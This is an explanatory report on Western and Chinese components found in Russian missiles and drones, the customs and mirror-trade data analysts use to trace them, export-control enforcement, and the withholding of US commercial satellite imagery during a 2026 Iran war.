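An unnamed Ukrainian intelligence officer told Radio Svoboda in August 2026 that the Oreshnik, a ballistic missile Russia first used in 2024, contains only Russian and Belarusian components. The officer called it the only weapon that is fully Russia's own and said Russia could not build other effective precision weapons without foreign parts.

### From the Shahed to the Geran-4

The first Shahed-136 that Ukrainian forces publicly documented, near Kupiansk on 13 September 2022, had the Russian name "Geran-2" on its airframe, according to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*. That November, investigators from Conflict Armament Research compared the design and components of several drones Russia had used in Ukraine with those of Iranian drones they had documented in the Middle East. Their report, *Dissecting Iranian Drones Employed by Russia in Ukraine* (2022), concluded that the drones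 came from Iran despite their Russian names.

In July 2023 Conflict Armament Research examined two Geran-2s and concluded from their differences from earlier drones that Russia was now making its own version. The new version still used components from at least 22 companies in at least seven countries, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia has likely started producing its domestic version of Shahed drones*. The same month, Conflict Armament Research named an Iranian company, Sarmad Electronic Sepahan, as the maker of two types of component in the drones. The company was not on any UN, EU or US sanctions list, and its involvement in Iran's drone production was previously unknown.

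Between 2022 and 2024, investigators documented nearly 2,000 components from 20 Shahed-136 drones and Russian versions of them. They identified the brands of more than 1,400, all but 15 of them foreign. About a third of the components that Conflict Armament Research documented in Russian missiles were Russian, five times the share in Russian drones.

The most recent date codes come from a Geran-4, a jet-powered drone made at Alabuga, Russia's largest drone production site. Ukrainian forces shot it down in mid-August 2026. The wreckage contained nearly 100 non-Russian components, according to a Ukrainian intelligence report described in Kyiv Independent's *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine*. They included the diode marked 2607, branded Vishay, an American company, and a microcontroller marked 2606, branded STMicroelectronics, a Franco-Italian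 company headquartered in Switzerland. Several timing chips with markings like those of another American company, CTS, dated from January to March 2026.

Only 12 of the components had readable dates. Seven were from 2026, three from 2025 and two from 2024. The undated ones could be older, but a large share of pre-war parts is unlikely if the 12 are typical. If half the drone's parts were pre-war, the chance that 12 picked at random would all be newer is about 1 in 4,000.

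### Larger counts and small samples

Ukraine's anti-corruption agency, the NACP, launched a public database with more than 2,000 entries on foreign components in weapons. By April 2025 it listed 4,672 components in 164 types of weapon (Ukrinform, *Russia replacing American components in Shahed drones with Chinese ones*). In August 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence, which now publishes the data, reported 5,816 components in 202 systems (LB.ua, *DIU identifies more than 5,800 foreign components in Russian weapons*, 2026).

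Almost all of the increase came from examining more types of Russian weapon. The average number of foreign parts per type barely changed, from 28.5 in 2025 to 28.8 in 2026. Ukrainian prosecutors gave the Kyiv Independent a much higher total of more than 16,000 foreign components. They may be counting repeated finds, or parts that military intelligence has not published.

Counts of foreign components vary widely, even for a single type of missile. *Silicon Lifeline* found 31 in a Kh-101, while the office of the President of Ukraine gives more than 100. Investigators might have counted every chip in one case and each model only once in the other, or one wreck might have been more complete.

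The wreckage is also not a random sample of Russian weapons. Hayes acknowledges that field teams see only some of what Ukraine recovers and that its condition varies greatly. By April 2025 they had documented 18 Kh-101s but only one Oreshnik. The 20 Shahed-family drones are few compared with the more than 32,000 that Russia launched in 2025 alone, according to the Kyiv Independent. Ukrainian officials also have reason to emphasize Western parts because they want Western governments to enforce sanctions more strictly. In August 2026 they showed diplomats a small Nvidia computer from a cruise missile, along with other Western-made components.

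A single genuine chip made in 2026 and found in a Russian weapon proves that Russia can still get some new chips. But to estimate what share of Russia's imported chips is American, investigators would need a representative sample, which nobody has.

### Chinese parts, American chips

The KSE Institute, a Ukrainian research organization, examined 174 foreign components from Shahed, Lancet and Orlan-10 drones and attributed 69 percent of them to American companies (*Russia*, 2023). Romanenko reported that Chinese-made parts accounted for 60 to 65 percent of the electronics in a Geran-2 found in May 2025, with American parts second (*Share of Chinese electronics in Shahed drones grows to 65%*, 2025).

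The newer jet-powered drones don't fit this trend. *Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology* (Shumlianskyi) gives counts for one Geran-4 and one Geran-5, and UA.News gives the count for the K5-K, a smaller version of the Geran-5.

| Drone | Recovered | Foreign parts identified | American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geran-2 | May 2025 | Not given | In second place | 60–65% of electronics |
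| Geran-4 | August 2026 | 98 | 76 (78%) | 10 (10%) |
| Geran-5 | September 2026 | 115 | 81 (70%) | 11 (10%) |
| Geran-5 K5-K | Autumn 2026 | 93 | 52 (56%) | 10 (11%) |

The Geran-4 may be the same one the Kyiv Independent described, so the two reports should not count as independent evidence. Shumlianskyi also says Chinese parts made up 65 percent of the foreign electronics in Geran-2s "by May 2026". This looks like Romanenko's figure with the wrong year. If so, it is not evidence that the share has held steady.

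In May 2026, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's commissioner for sanctions policy, still saw the share of Chinese parts in Shahed-type drones rising. He took this as a sign that sanctions were working, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russian Shahed drones increasingly rely on Chinese parts* (2026). His reading is plausible for the Geran-2, since Chinese substitutes spare Russia the cost of smuggling. But if substitution were easy, Russia would probably have switched to Chinese parts in its newest drones as well.

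These counts also understate China's role. Shumlianskyi reports that Chinese manufacturers build the Geran-4 and Geran-5 flight computers specifically for Alabuga, using some Western chips. A Texas Instruments processor in one of these computers counts as American, although a Chinese company may have bought it and sold it to Russia as part of the finished computer. The engines, made from Chinese parts, add little to a count of electronics.

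A chip's country of origin can be unclear because many companies design chips and pay factories in other countries to make them. The STMicroelectronics microcontroller in the Geran-4 came from a Swiss-based company but was assembled and tested in Malaysia.

### What the manufacturers say

A brand on a chip does not prove that the company sold it to Russia. Hayes found no evidence that any of the manufacturers had exported missile or drone components directly to Iran or North Korea, or to Russia since the 2022 invasion. There was also no evidence that they had known about the military use before the sale. Vlasiuk told the Kyiv Independent that the products go through three or four intermediaries, and that Kyiv does not accuse the manufacturers of supplying Russia directly.

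When Reuters asked companies about the findings of *Silicon Lifeline* in 2022, they said they complied with sanctions and had stopped selling to Russia, according to the Reuters report carried by Dawn. Among the American chipmakers, Analog Devices said it had closed its Russian business and told its distributors to halt shipments, Texas Instruments said the parts were designed for commercial products, and AMD said it strictly followed export laws. The German company Infineon said it was "deeply concerned" about its products being used for purposes they were not designed for.

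In 2026 the Kyiv Independent and its partners sent manufacturers pictures of the components from the Geran-4. STMicroelectronics did not discuss the microcontroller but said it no longer operated in Russia and had a compliance program. Vishay said it had blocked all shipments to Russia in February 2022, but did not explain how the diode got there. CTS did not reply.

All of these statements may be true. But to trace the diode, investigators need to know who bought the batch from the seventh week of 2026, and Vishay's policy on shipments to Russia doesn't identify the buyer. A manufacturer may not know either. When Conflict Armament Research asked an EU company about a signal relay found in a North Korean missile, the company said it sold the part through several distributors, without serial numbers, and could not trace later sales, including those online. Other manufacturers have been able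 to help, as with the Japanese component, and Vlasiuk says companies have reported 20 successful operations to block supplies.

Even an individual number may not identify the buyer. Ukrainian investigators recovered eight Lithuanian SIM cards from drones that Russia launched in 2025. Each card has its own number, so the operator, Tele2 Lietuva, could establish that buyers had activated all eight in 2024. Lithuania did not require identification from buyers of prepaid cards until 1 January 2025, so the company could only say it suspected specialized groups of buying and reselling them.

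## Following the chips through customs records

Once investigators know who made a chip found in a Russian missile, they can use customs records to see who ships that manufacturer's products to Russia and who receives them there. The records seldom link a particular chip to a particular shipment. In 2022 Reuters had evidence from missiles opened in Ukraine and from Russian customs files but could not trace how any particular chip had reached a weapon.

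### What one record contains

In March 2021 a Russian company imported $600,000 worth of Texas Instruments electronics through a Hong Kong distributor, according to customs records that RUSI examined and Euronews reported on. A full customs record contains more details than these.

| Field | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Date | When the goods entered Russia | They may have left the seller before sanctions began |
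| Sender | The company that sold or shipped the goods | It may be a new firm with no other business |
| Recipient | The importer in Russia | It is usually a trader, not a weapons factory |
| HS code | The class of goods | The class is broad, and the importer may declare the wrong one |
| Declared value | The price on paper | The real payment may differ |
| Brand | The company whose name is on the goods | That company may not have known of the sale |
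| Country of origin | Where a factory made the goods | The company behind them may be based elsewhere |
| Country of dispatch | Where the final shipment to Russia began | The goods may only have passed through |

The HS code is an international customs number that classifies traded goods. Its first six digits mean the same everywhere, and Russia adds four more. Code 8542 covers integrated circuits, and 854231 narrows that to processors and controllers. Neither code identifies a chip's model, so a chip for a guidance computer and a chip for a washing machine can have the same code.

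### Where the records come from

After the invasion Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics. It still releases totals for broad groups of goods, but the breakdown by country remained unpublished in November 2026, according to the newspaper Kommersant. Commercial data companies still obtain individual import records and sell them.

Reuters bought Russian records from three of these companies. Only one had data for 2022, so Reuters compared a sample of that company's earlier records with those of the other two and found that the dates, buyers, sellers and product codes matched. This makes it unlikely that the company invented its data. But the check did not cover the 2022 records, and it could not detect false customs declarations, because the same false details would appear in all three companies' records.

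Reuters found in these records more than 15,000 shipments of Western electronic components that reached Russia between the invasion on 24 February 2022 and the end of May. More than 7,700 contained parts from Analog Devices. Texas Instruments said that it had sent 36 of the shipments itself and an authorized distributor had sent six, and that these were already on their way when the war began. Third-party sellers had sent nearly 1,300 other shipments containing its products.

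A later Reuters review avoided the problem of goods in transit by starting on 1 April. Cyprus Mail's *The supply chain that keeps tech flowing to Russia* (2022) reports that at least $2.6 billion of computer and other electronic components entered Russia in the seven months to 31 October. At least $777 million worth of these components came from five Western companies whose chips investigators had found in Russian weapons.

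Reporters also used the records to find the middlemen. Azu International was registered in Turkey in March 2022, began shipping American computer parts to Russia a week later, and exported at least $20 million of components in seven months. One of its founders also managed a German wholesaler. Before the war, the wholesaler had supplied a Moscow customer that later bought from Azu. The founder told Reuters that the German firm had stopped selling to Russia, now sold to Turkey and had not circumvented sanctions. The customs records show Azu's sales to Russia, but not whether the goods came from the German firm.

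### From wreckage to product codes

Researchers at the KSE Institute, part of the Kyiv School of Economics, used customs records to estimate the whole trade. Bilousova, Gribanovskiy and colleagues (2023), in *Russia’s Military Capacity and the Role of Imported Components*, worked in five steps:

1. They started with 1,057 foreign components from 58 pieces of Russian military equipment recovered in Ukraine.
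2. They identified the 155 companies, based in 19 countries, that had produced the components.
3. They searched a database of Russian imports for everything those companies' brands had sent to Russia in 2022. The goods fell under 1,185 HS codes.
4. They went through the codes one by one and discarded those for purely civilian goods, which left 385 codes for "critical components".
5. They added up all Russian imports under those 385 codes, whoever had produced the goods.

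The total for 2022 was $26.0 billion, down 16 percent from 2021. This is far more than Russia spent on chips for missiles, because the codes also cover many car parts and ordinary computer components. The 155 companies accounted for only $2.9 billion of the total, or 11 percent.

Analysts also have to decide which names in the records belong to the same company. For March to May 2022, Reuters counted about 200 shipments of AMD components and nearly 700 of components from Xilinx, which AMD owns. Anyone who searched only for "AMD" would have missed more than three-quarters of the company's shipments. The KSE team assigned producers to the countries where they were headquartered, but could not do so for every name.

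A second study, *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2024), distinguishes between the places that a single shipment can involve. An American company's chip might be made in Malaysia, sold through a trader in Hong Kong and shipped to Moscow from mainland China. The table gives shares of the $8.77 billion of high-priority goods that Russia imported from January to October 2023. The "coalition" is the group of governments that restrict exports to Russia, including the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

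| Question | Coalition countries | Mainland China |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the producer's headquarters? | 43.9% | 41.0% |
| Where did a factory make the goods? | 20.9% | 63.1% |
| Where is the company that sold them to Russia? | 9.7% | 38.0% |
| Where did they leave for Russia? | 4.8% | 53.2% |

Hong Kong companies made another 30.9 percent of the final sales. The first row shows that nearly half the goods still came from companies based in coalition countries, though mostly through other sellers. Producers with no assigned country made up 8 percent, so the coalition's true share may be somewhat higher. Read alone, the last row would wrongly suggest that the controls had almost ended Russia's access to Western goods.

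The same study found that imports of high-priority goods fell from an average of $1.04 billion a month before the controls to $565 million between March and July 2022, then recovered. It gives the average for January to October 2023 as $932 million, 10 percent below the level before the controls. But the total of $8.77 billion for those ten months works out to $877 million a month, which is about 16 percent below that level. The $932 million figure matches the average for the whole recovery from August 2022, so the study probably mislabeled it.

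The choice of baseline matters even more, because Russia imported $1.59 billion of these goods a month in the last quarter of 2021, apparently to build up stocks before the war. Without that quarter, the pre-war average falls to about $890 million a month, almost the same as in 2023.

### The Common High Priority List

Before 2023, customs officers had trouble telling which shipments to stop. The coalition's lists of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, differed by country and did not match HS codes. Of the 385 codes in the first KSE study, only 170 were on the EU's dual-use list.

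The Common High Priority List connected the evidence from wreckage with customs data. Governments could learn from the wreckage which products Russian weapons needed, and from customs data which codes those products were shipped under. The United States published a first set of codes in 2023, shortly before the first KSE study. By September the coalition had a common list of 45 six-digit codes, which has since grown to 50.

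The list has six tiers. Tier 1 consists of integrated circuits, because Russia's precision-guided weapons depend on them, Russia cannot make them, and few manufacturers elsewhere do. Lower tiers include radio and navigation parts, bearings, optics, and the machine tools that arms factories use. The six-digit codes are easy for customs officers to check, but they also cover civilian goods. The KSE team therefore left some of these goods, such as smartphones, out of its own list of critical components.

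### Reading the trade from the other side

Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) report in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, a quarterly KSE study of goods on the priority list, that the Russian records available through unofficial channels are no longer complete after 2023. They therefore relied on mirror data, trade figures from a country's partners that are used when its own are missing or doubted. India's export statistics, for example, may show purchases that Russia doesn't disclose.

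Tier 3.A goods include electronic components, navigation equipment and digital cameras. In an average month of 2023, Russia imported $1 million to $10 million of them from India. Monthly imports rose to $69 million in June 2024 and $137 million in August, then fell to $7 million in September.

This is only half the evidence for transshipment, the practice of sending goods through a third country. An analyst would also look for a rise in coalition exports of the same goods to India shortly beforehand, roughly matching the extra $127 million or more that India sent to Russia in August. Without that rise, the goods might have come from Indian factories, from China or from existing stocks. A single large order or a wrong customs code could also produce a jump, and trade between India and Russia was already growing.

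The timing of the fall suggests that American pressure caused it. In July 2024 a senior US Treasury official reportedly warned Indian banks about handling payments for sensitive goods. Exports peaked the month after the warning, perhaps because buyers had already paid, and then fell by 95 percent. But the banks would have had reason to stop such payments wherever the goods came from.

For Central Asia, analysts have more evidence of shipments into the region than of shipments onward to Russia. Exports of network equipment from Sweden, the United States and Latvia to Russia's partners in the Eurasian customs union rose after the invasion, and Kazakhstan is the most common destination in suspected schemes. But exports from the Netherlands, previously Russia's main supplier of this equipment, did not rise. Some of the increase may also come from Kazakh companies importing directly what they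 used to buy through Russian dealers. Kazakhstan's export data stopped in February 2024, so analysts cannot see whether later shipments continued to Russia.

Researchers have become more cautious about this route. In *Using the financial system to enforce export controls*, Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues (2024) described "massive increases" in coalition exports to Armenia, Georgia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic, and thought the goods likely ended up in Russia. But in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) found little evidence of large-scale diversion through the customs union. Both findings can be right, because a small country's imports can multiply and still supply only a small share of what Russia needs.

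Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates buy so much from coalition countries that goods bound for Russia would hardly change the totals. The Emirates publish no product-level trade statistics, although an earlier KSE study traced about 5 percent of Russia's 2023 priority imports there.

### Two answers about the same trade

The first two issues of the tracker, from April and July 2026, relied on mirror data and found that Russia's imports of priority goods had fallen by more than half for an extended period. For the third, KSE researchers compared the export statistics with records of individual import transactions. KSE's *Official trade statistics may not fully reflect the true volume* (2026), published on 14 October, gives a very different account of the trade from the first two issues.

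| | Partners' export statistics | With import transactions added |
|---|---|---|
| Russian imports of priority goods | Down by more than half for an extended period | At or above pre-war levels in 2023, then lower in 2024 |
| Hong Kong's exports to Russia | Down by more than half since the invasion | Perhaps doubled |
| China's share of the trade | More than 75% | About 50–70%, depending on the month |
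| Goods that Russia imports more of than before | Machine tools | Microelectronics |

The new figures are estimates because the transaction records are incomplete, but they differ from the export statistics by too much to ignore. The gap is $5 billion to $6 billion for Hong Kong and $6 billion to $7 billion for China, compared with under $1 billion for coalition countries. Export statistics usually leave out shipping costs that import records include, but those costs could not explain a three- to fourfold difference in Hong Kong's exports of chips and other electronics. Confusion over whether shipments left from Hong Kong or the mainland can't fully explain the gaps either, because it would make one export total too low and the other too high, and both are too low.

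Chinese and Hong Kong exporters have a reason to hide sales that could bring American sanctions. KSE found that China's gap lies almost entirely in Tier 1, the most sensitive goods, which is consistent with exporters hiding sales but doesn't prove it.

The same disagreement arose in 2022, when the US Commerce Department said that Russia's access to semiconductors had fallen by nearly 70 percent. Reuters found in Russian customs records that the declared value of semiconductor imports had risen sharply. The department said it had analyzed different data.

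On the present evidence, the controls caused a severe shortage for several months in 2022, and Russia then rebuilt most of the trade through other countries. The controls may still have had a lasting effect. Russia was expanding its arms industry and would probably have bought more without them. Higher prices also mean the same spending buys fewer parts.

### What Russia pays

Risinger and Hilgenstock calculate a price premium as the extra amount Russia pays, as a percentage of the price other buyers pay. Russia's premium on priority goods from China reached about 300 percent in 2025, meaning it paid about four times as much as China's other customers. Yet its premium over world prices, across all suppliers, stayed below 50 percent for most of the war.

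The two results are compatible because Chinese goods are often cheap. Suppose a part costs China's other customers $10 and the average buyer worldwide $30. If Russia pays a Chinese seller $40, it pays 300 percent more than China's other customers but only 33 percent more than the worldwide average.

According to The Moscow Times (2025), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies also found that Chinese prices for export-controlled goods rose by 87 percent for Russia between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 percent for other countries.

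Some of the increase may come from Russia buying higher-grade Chinese goods rather than from a mark-up. HS codes cover both cheap and expensive versions of a product, so if Russian factories replaced high-grade German machine tools with high-grade Chinese ones, the average price of Russia's Chinese imports would rise even if each machine cost the same as before. Risinger and Hilgenstock make no claim about causes and warn that the results depend heavily on how they treat extreme prices and different units. They found the smallest Chinese premiums in Tiers 1 and 2, so the 300 percent figure should not be applied to chips.

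### Enforcement through 2026

Governments often respond to this evidence by putting individual companies on sanctions lists. In July 2021 the United States restricted trade with GK Radiant, a Moscow electronics distributor, and its imports collapsed. That November, Titan-Micro began importing Western components from some of the same suppliers. Its registered address was a wooden house in a forest, but an employee told Reuters that the staff worked in a Moscow office building where GK Radiant also had its office. Titan-Micro had existed since about February 2021, so its founding was not a response to the restrictions, but it may have taken over GK Radiant's business.

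The Indian case suggests that pressure on banks can affect many traders at once. In 2025 the EU restricted smaller banks that helped reroute sanctioned goods and added export controls on items such as spare parts for machine tools, according to KSE's *2025 Year End Assessment* (2026). The United States did less, and The Cipher Brief's *Russia's War Economy Lifeline* reports that the Trump administration imposed no new sanctions on Russia in its first nine months.

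The Cipher Brief also says that Turkey, the Emirates and China handled 86.2 percent of battlefield goods "over the past year". That number, which includes Hong Kong, comes from the KSE study of January to October 2023, so it cannot show whether enforcement in 2025 worked.

Russia's imports of Western goods without the brand owners' permission did fall, to about $2 billion a month from roughly $4 billion when Moscow first allowed them, according to The Moscow Times (2026). But Russia had itself removed cosmetics and perfumes from the scheme and tightened checks on goods coming through Kazakhstan, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to Western enforcement.

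KSE Institute's *Sanctions and the Russian Economy* (2026) noted further measures against circumvention. Chinese customs data show that China's exports of all goods to Russia grew by more than 20 percent in the first half of 2026, to $61 billion (BOFIT, 2026). It is too early to say how much of that growth was in priority goods.

Some supplies come from companies that never left Russia. *Down the loophole* (Panov, 2026) identified 27 European companies whose subsidiaries still supply Russia's arms industry with products such as lubricants and machine tools. The companies' combined turnover from 2022 to 2025 exceeded 177 billion rubles, but that figure includes civilian sales and does not measure how much went to arms factories.

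### Missing and false records

Analysts can correct for late reports more easily than for false ones. If an importer declares a controlled chip under the code for a harmless part, the chip is missing from every total based on the priority list. Investigators may still find the chip by searching for its brand, unless the importer omits the brand from the declaration.

About 180 product codes also dropped to zero at the end of 2024 in the customs data that The Insider was following, according to a summary on benborges.xyz (2025). All of them covered goods that the EU or the United States restricts. Companies whose only import had been one of these products were still in business, which suggests that someone had removed the records and that the trade had continued.

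Mirror data cannot fully replace Russian customs records. Kommersant reports that statistics from more than 50 partner countries now cover about 70 percent of Russia's imports, down from over 80 percent before 2022, because more of the trade goes through countries that don't promptly publish their figures. Risinger and colleagues put the coverage at 97 to 98 percent, but they include countries that report late. Even if every country reported, the data would miss some shipments, as the Hong Kong figures show.

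Investigators can usually trace goods through customs records only as far as a Russian trading company, because arms manufacturers seldom appear as buyers. To follow the goods further, they need other records. For example, customs records alone would have shown SMT-iLogic, a St. Petersburg importer, only as an electronics firm importing electronics, but financial documents suggest it was buying Western parts for the company that makes the Orlan-10 drone.

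## The withholding of satellite images during the 2026 Iran war

Russia made its trade harder to follow when it stopped publishing detailed customs statistics. Analysts lost part of their other main source, satellite images, in March 2026, when American companies began to delay or withhold images of the Middle East. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran on 28 February, and Iran was firing missiles and drones at American bases around the Gulf.

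Outsiders depend heavily on two of these companies, Planet and Vantor, as Jassem (2026) explains in *Iran war has shown the world the limits of US satellite dominance*. Planet provides daily coverage, while Vantor takes sharper images of chosen places. Vantor was called Maxar when it photographed Russian camps near Ukraine.

### From four days to indefinitely

In the first week of the war, images still came out quickly. On 2 March CNN published one of a smoking operations center in Kuwait where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members. The Pentagon had not yet released details of the attack. *Blind Spots* (2026), a Columbia Journalism Review investigation, dates Planet's first restriction to 6 March, when the company began delaying new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by four days.

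Planet then lengthened the delay to 14 days and expanded the area it covered to include all of Iran and nearby allied bases. CJR dates the notice of this change to 11 March, but CBS News, which received a copy from the company, reports in *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026) that Planet sent it on 9 March.

On 4 April, Planet told customers that it would indefinitely withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict region at the US government's request, Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters. The new policy also applied to images taken since 9 March. Under the 14-day delay, images taken up to 21 March should already have been on sale, so Planet was apparently withdrawing some that customers could have bought. According to Michigan Public (2026), Planet promised exceptions for urgent needs and the public interest, and expected the policy to last until the conflict ended.

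SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported on 5 July that Planet had restored its Middle East imagery. Other evidence suggests that some restrictions lasted into the autumn.

### An order, a request or a company's choice

Since 1992, American satellite companies have needed a license from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The license lets the government order a company to withhold images for reasons of national security, a power known as shutter control. The constitutional protection of the press offers little defense against such an order because it goes to a satellite company, not a newspaper. In 2020 the government narrowed this power. CJR reports that restrictions must now cover the smallest area and last the shortest time necessary. In the new rules, the government also acknowledged that foreign satellites can supply much of the same imagery.

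The government has never formally invoked shutter control, according to CJR. SatNews (2026) used the term for the Iran restrictions in May, but Planet's email to customers described a request that companies withhold images "voluntarily". Planet said the government had played an even smaller role in the March delays. The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war* reports that Planet had consulted experts inside and outside government, but that a spokesperson said, "It is Planet's decision".

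Vantor imposed its own controls, which can limit who orders new images, or buys old ones, of areas where American and allied forces are operating or that adversaries are attacking. The company told Gohd (2026), in *'It probably will start a precedent'*, that it had not done so in response to a specific government request. It told CJR that it had received no explicit request at all, which is hard to reconcile with Planet's statement that the government had asked every provider. Officials may have seen little need to ask Vantor, which had restricted images of American bases for years.

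Vantor made an exception for journalists. Its News Bureau program would continue to supply images of Iran and other parts of the Middle East without delay. The program has never shared images of American, NATO or allied forces, so a newspaper might get a picture of a wrecked Iranian missile plant but not of an American radar in the same condition. Vantor's occasional public releases of images from the Gulf stopped in March.

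In *What U.S. Restrictions on Satellite Imagery Mean for Iran Reporting*, New York Times visual investigator Koettl counts five American providers that cut off high-resolution images of Iran and its neighbors. Koettl says the cutoff applied to customers who regularly publish images, such as newspapers and policy institutes. Some private customers may therefore have continued to receive images that the public could not see.

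The companies could legally have refused the government's request, but they had a strong commercial reason to agree. MigNews (2026), summarizing a New York Times investigation, reports that American defense and intelligence agencies provide up to 59 percent of some operators' revenue. A request also suited the government because it avoided the limits that the 2020 rules place on a formal order. MigNews also reports similar gaps over Edwards Air Force Base in California and in Djibouti, Cyprus, Crete and South Sudan, a very wide area for a restriction meant to protect troops from Iran.

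### Earlier restrictions

Governments had found several ways to limit commercial images before 2026.

| Place and date | How access was limited | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Israel, since the 1990s | A law limits how detailed American companies' images can be | Congress |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | The US government bought exclusive rights | The Pentagon, as a customer |
| Gaza, 2023 | Companies delayed or limited images | Planet and Maxar |
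| Ukraine, 2024 | Satellite companies agreed to limit distribution | Ukraine and the companies |
| Ukraine, March 2025 | Washington cut off access to images it had bought | The US government |
| Iran and the Gulf, April 2026 | The US government asked companies to withhold images | Planet agreed; Vantor cited its own policy |

The Kyl–Bingaman Amendment bars American companies from selling satellite images of Israel that are more detailed than those available from other commercial sources. For years the limit was a resolution of 2 meters. NOAA relaxed it to 0.4 meters after acknowledging that twelve companies in eight countries already offered sharper images than the old limit allowed, according to KeepTrack, a satellite-tracking website. The amendment is the only American restriction on satellite imagery that names a particular country.

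In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon bought exclusive rights to IKONOS images of the country. IKONOS was the only commercial satellite that could photograph Afghanistan at high resolution, so one contract was enough to keep new images from everyone else. The satellite's operator had released pictures of the ruined World Trade Center in the week after 11 September, but then worked closely with the government to keep most current images from the press, according to Nieman Reports. By 2026 there were many more sellers, some of them Chinese, so a contract with one company could not achieve the same result.

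In 2025, after President Trump paused aid and intelligence to Ukraine, the US government suspended Ukraine's access to unclassified commercial images that Washington had already bought. It could do this without asking the companies to do anything. CJR reports that other governments then became more interested in owning satellites.

Nathaniel Raymond, who directs Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, told CJR that the 2026 limits were "business as usual", except that the public knew about them. The practice was old, but CJR describes the scope and duration of these limits as unprecedented.

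### Could the images have helped Iran?

Before a strike, satellite images may show an attacker where troops, aircraft and supplies are. Afterward, they can show whether a missile hit its target and, if not, how far it missed.

Townsend (2021) argued that commercial satellite images could have helped Iran improve its aim after its January 2020 missile attack on al-Asad, an Iraqi air base that housed American troops. High-quality Planet images of the damage soon became public. Without them, Townsend argued, Iran had only fragmentary eyewitness reports and could not have flown a drone over the base unopposed. Iran chose not to attack again, so the case shows only a potential harm.

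Planet gave a similar reason in 2026. AsiaOne reports that the company feared uncontrolled distribution might give adversaries a tactical advantage. SatNews cites frontline reports indicating that forces in the region had used commercial images to monitor camps and supply lines early in the war. But CJR found no evidence that Iran had used images from any American supplier.

A delay helps most against attacks on things that move. Aircraft and troops may leave within hours, so a two-week-old image is a poor guide to where they are. Sam Lair, who helped estimate the capacity of North Korea's enrichment plants, told CJR that a two-week delay "solves the targeting problem" and that he was not sure an indefinite one did. Lair may have overstated this slightly, because even an old image could show Iran that it had destroyed a radar and need not strike again unless the radar was repaired. But that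 would justify a longer delay only for images of particular bases, not for the whole of Iran.

### What Iran could already see

Townsend's argument depended on Iran having no good alternative, but by 2026 it had at least one. In September 2024, Iran's Revolutionary Guards acquired TEE-01B, a Chinese-built satellite already in orbit, according to leaked Iranian documents obtained by the Financial Times (More, *Nvidia chips trained Chinese satellite AI linked to Iran's attacks*). In May 2026, the US State Department sanctioned Chang Guang, which runs China's largest commercial satellite network, and three other entities over images that it said had enabled Iranian strikes on American forces. The US government later linked Chinese images to an Iranian missile strike that killed three American soldiers (Sunil 2026, *Chinese satellite intel linked to Iranian strikes that killed three American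 soldiers*).

The evidence for these American accusations is not public. Iran's publications are easier to check. In the spring it released satellite images of more than a hundred successful strikes on sites belonging to the United States and its partners. Washington Post reporters compared them with older Planet images and coarser European ones, and concluded that they appeared genuine. Iran therefore had detailed pictures of the damage even though American companies were withholding theirs.

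The published images do not show how soon after each strike Iran received them. Unlike Planet's fleet, one satellite cannot photograph every base every day, so the American restrictions may have made Iran's information slower or less complete, though they could not have cut Iran off from satellite images entirely.

### The school at Minab and the damaged bases

On the first day of the war, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iran said it killed 175 people. Foreign reporters could not reach the site, and the Pentagon initially disputed American responsibility. Planet's images showed that the strike had also destroyed buildings in a neighboring compound of the Revolutionary Guards' navy. Together with other evidence, the images helped several news organizations conclude that the United States had probably carried out the attack, apparently by mistake. CBS News reported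 that a preliminary assessment had reached the same conclusion.

Planet published those images before its restrictions began. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that independent checks matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while the facts are still in dispute. Even a four-day delay misses that period. Investigators can still correct a false account after a two-week delay, but fewer people may be paying attention by then. If the images never come out, investigators may not be able to correct it at all.

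The restrictions also covered damage that the American government had reason to play down. On 6 May the Washington Post reported that Iranian strikes had damaged or destroyed 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites, far more than officials had acknowledged. The reporters checked Iran's images by laying them over the latest Planet images they could get. The Planet images also showed ten damaged or destroyed structures that were missing from the Iranian set. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, said newer Planet images would have made the analysis more precise and removed any doubt that the Iranian pictures were real.

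SatNews says investigations "confirmed a direct link" between the restrictions and efforts to hide this damage. The Post's count shows that the government had something embarrassing to hide, but not that it asked for the restrictions to hide it. Lair also suspected that embarrassment was a motive, though he called this a guess. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which studies space policy, thought the restrictions were more likely to limit what Americans understood about the war than to affect the fighting. Protecting troops and avoiding embarrassment could both have been motives, and the officials CJR approached would not discuss them.

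### What other satellites supplied

Analysts replaced some of the missing images. The European company Airbus sold high-resolution images for a few hundred dollars each, and websites in Australia, South Korea and Germany resold pictures from other countries' satellites. MizarVision, a Chinese company, also published pictures of American military activity during the war.

The free satellite images from Copernicus, the European Union's Earth-observation program, were especially useful for large objects and wide areas. Reporters used them to document the destruction of towns in southern Lebanon and to find tankers that were probably loading at Kharg Island, Iran's main oil port. On 8 May Reuters used them to identify a suspected oil spill nearby that covered dozens of square kilometers. Copernicus was sometimes also faster than Planet, whose rules at the time delayed new images of places inside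 the restricted area by two weeks. On 11 March an Iranian drone set fire to oil storage tanks at Salalah, in Oman, and a Copernicus satellite photographed the fire two days later. TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* (2026) includes the image.

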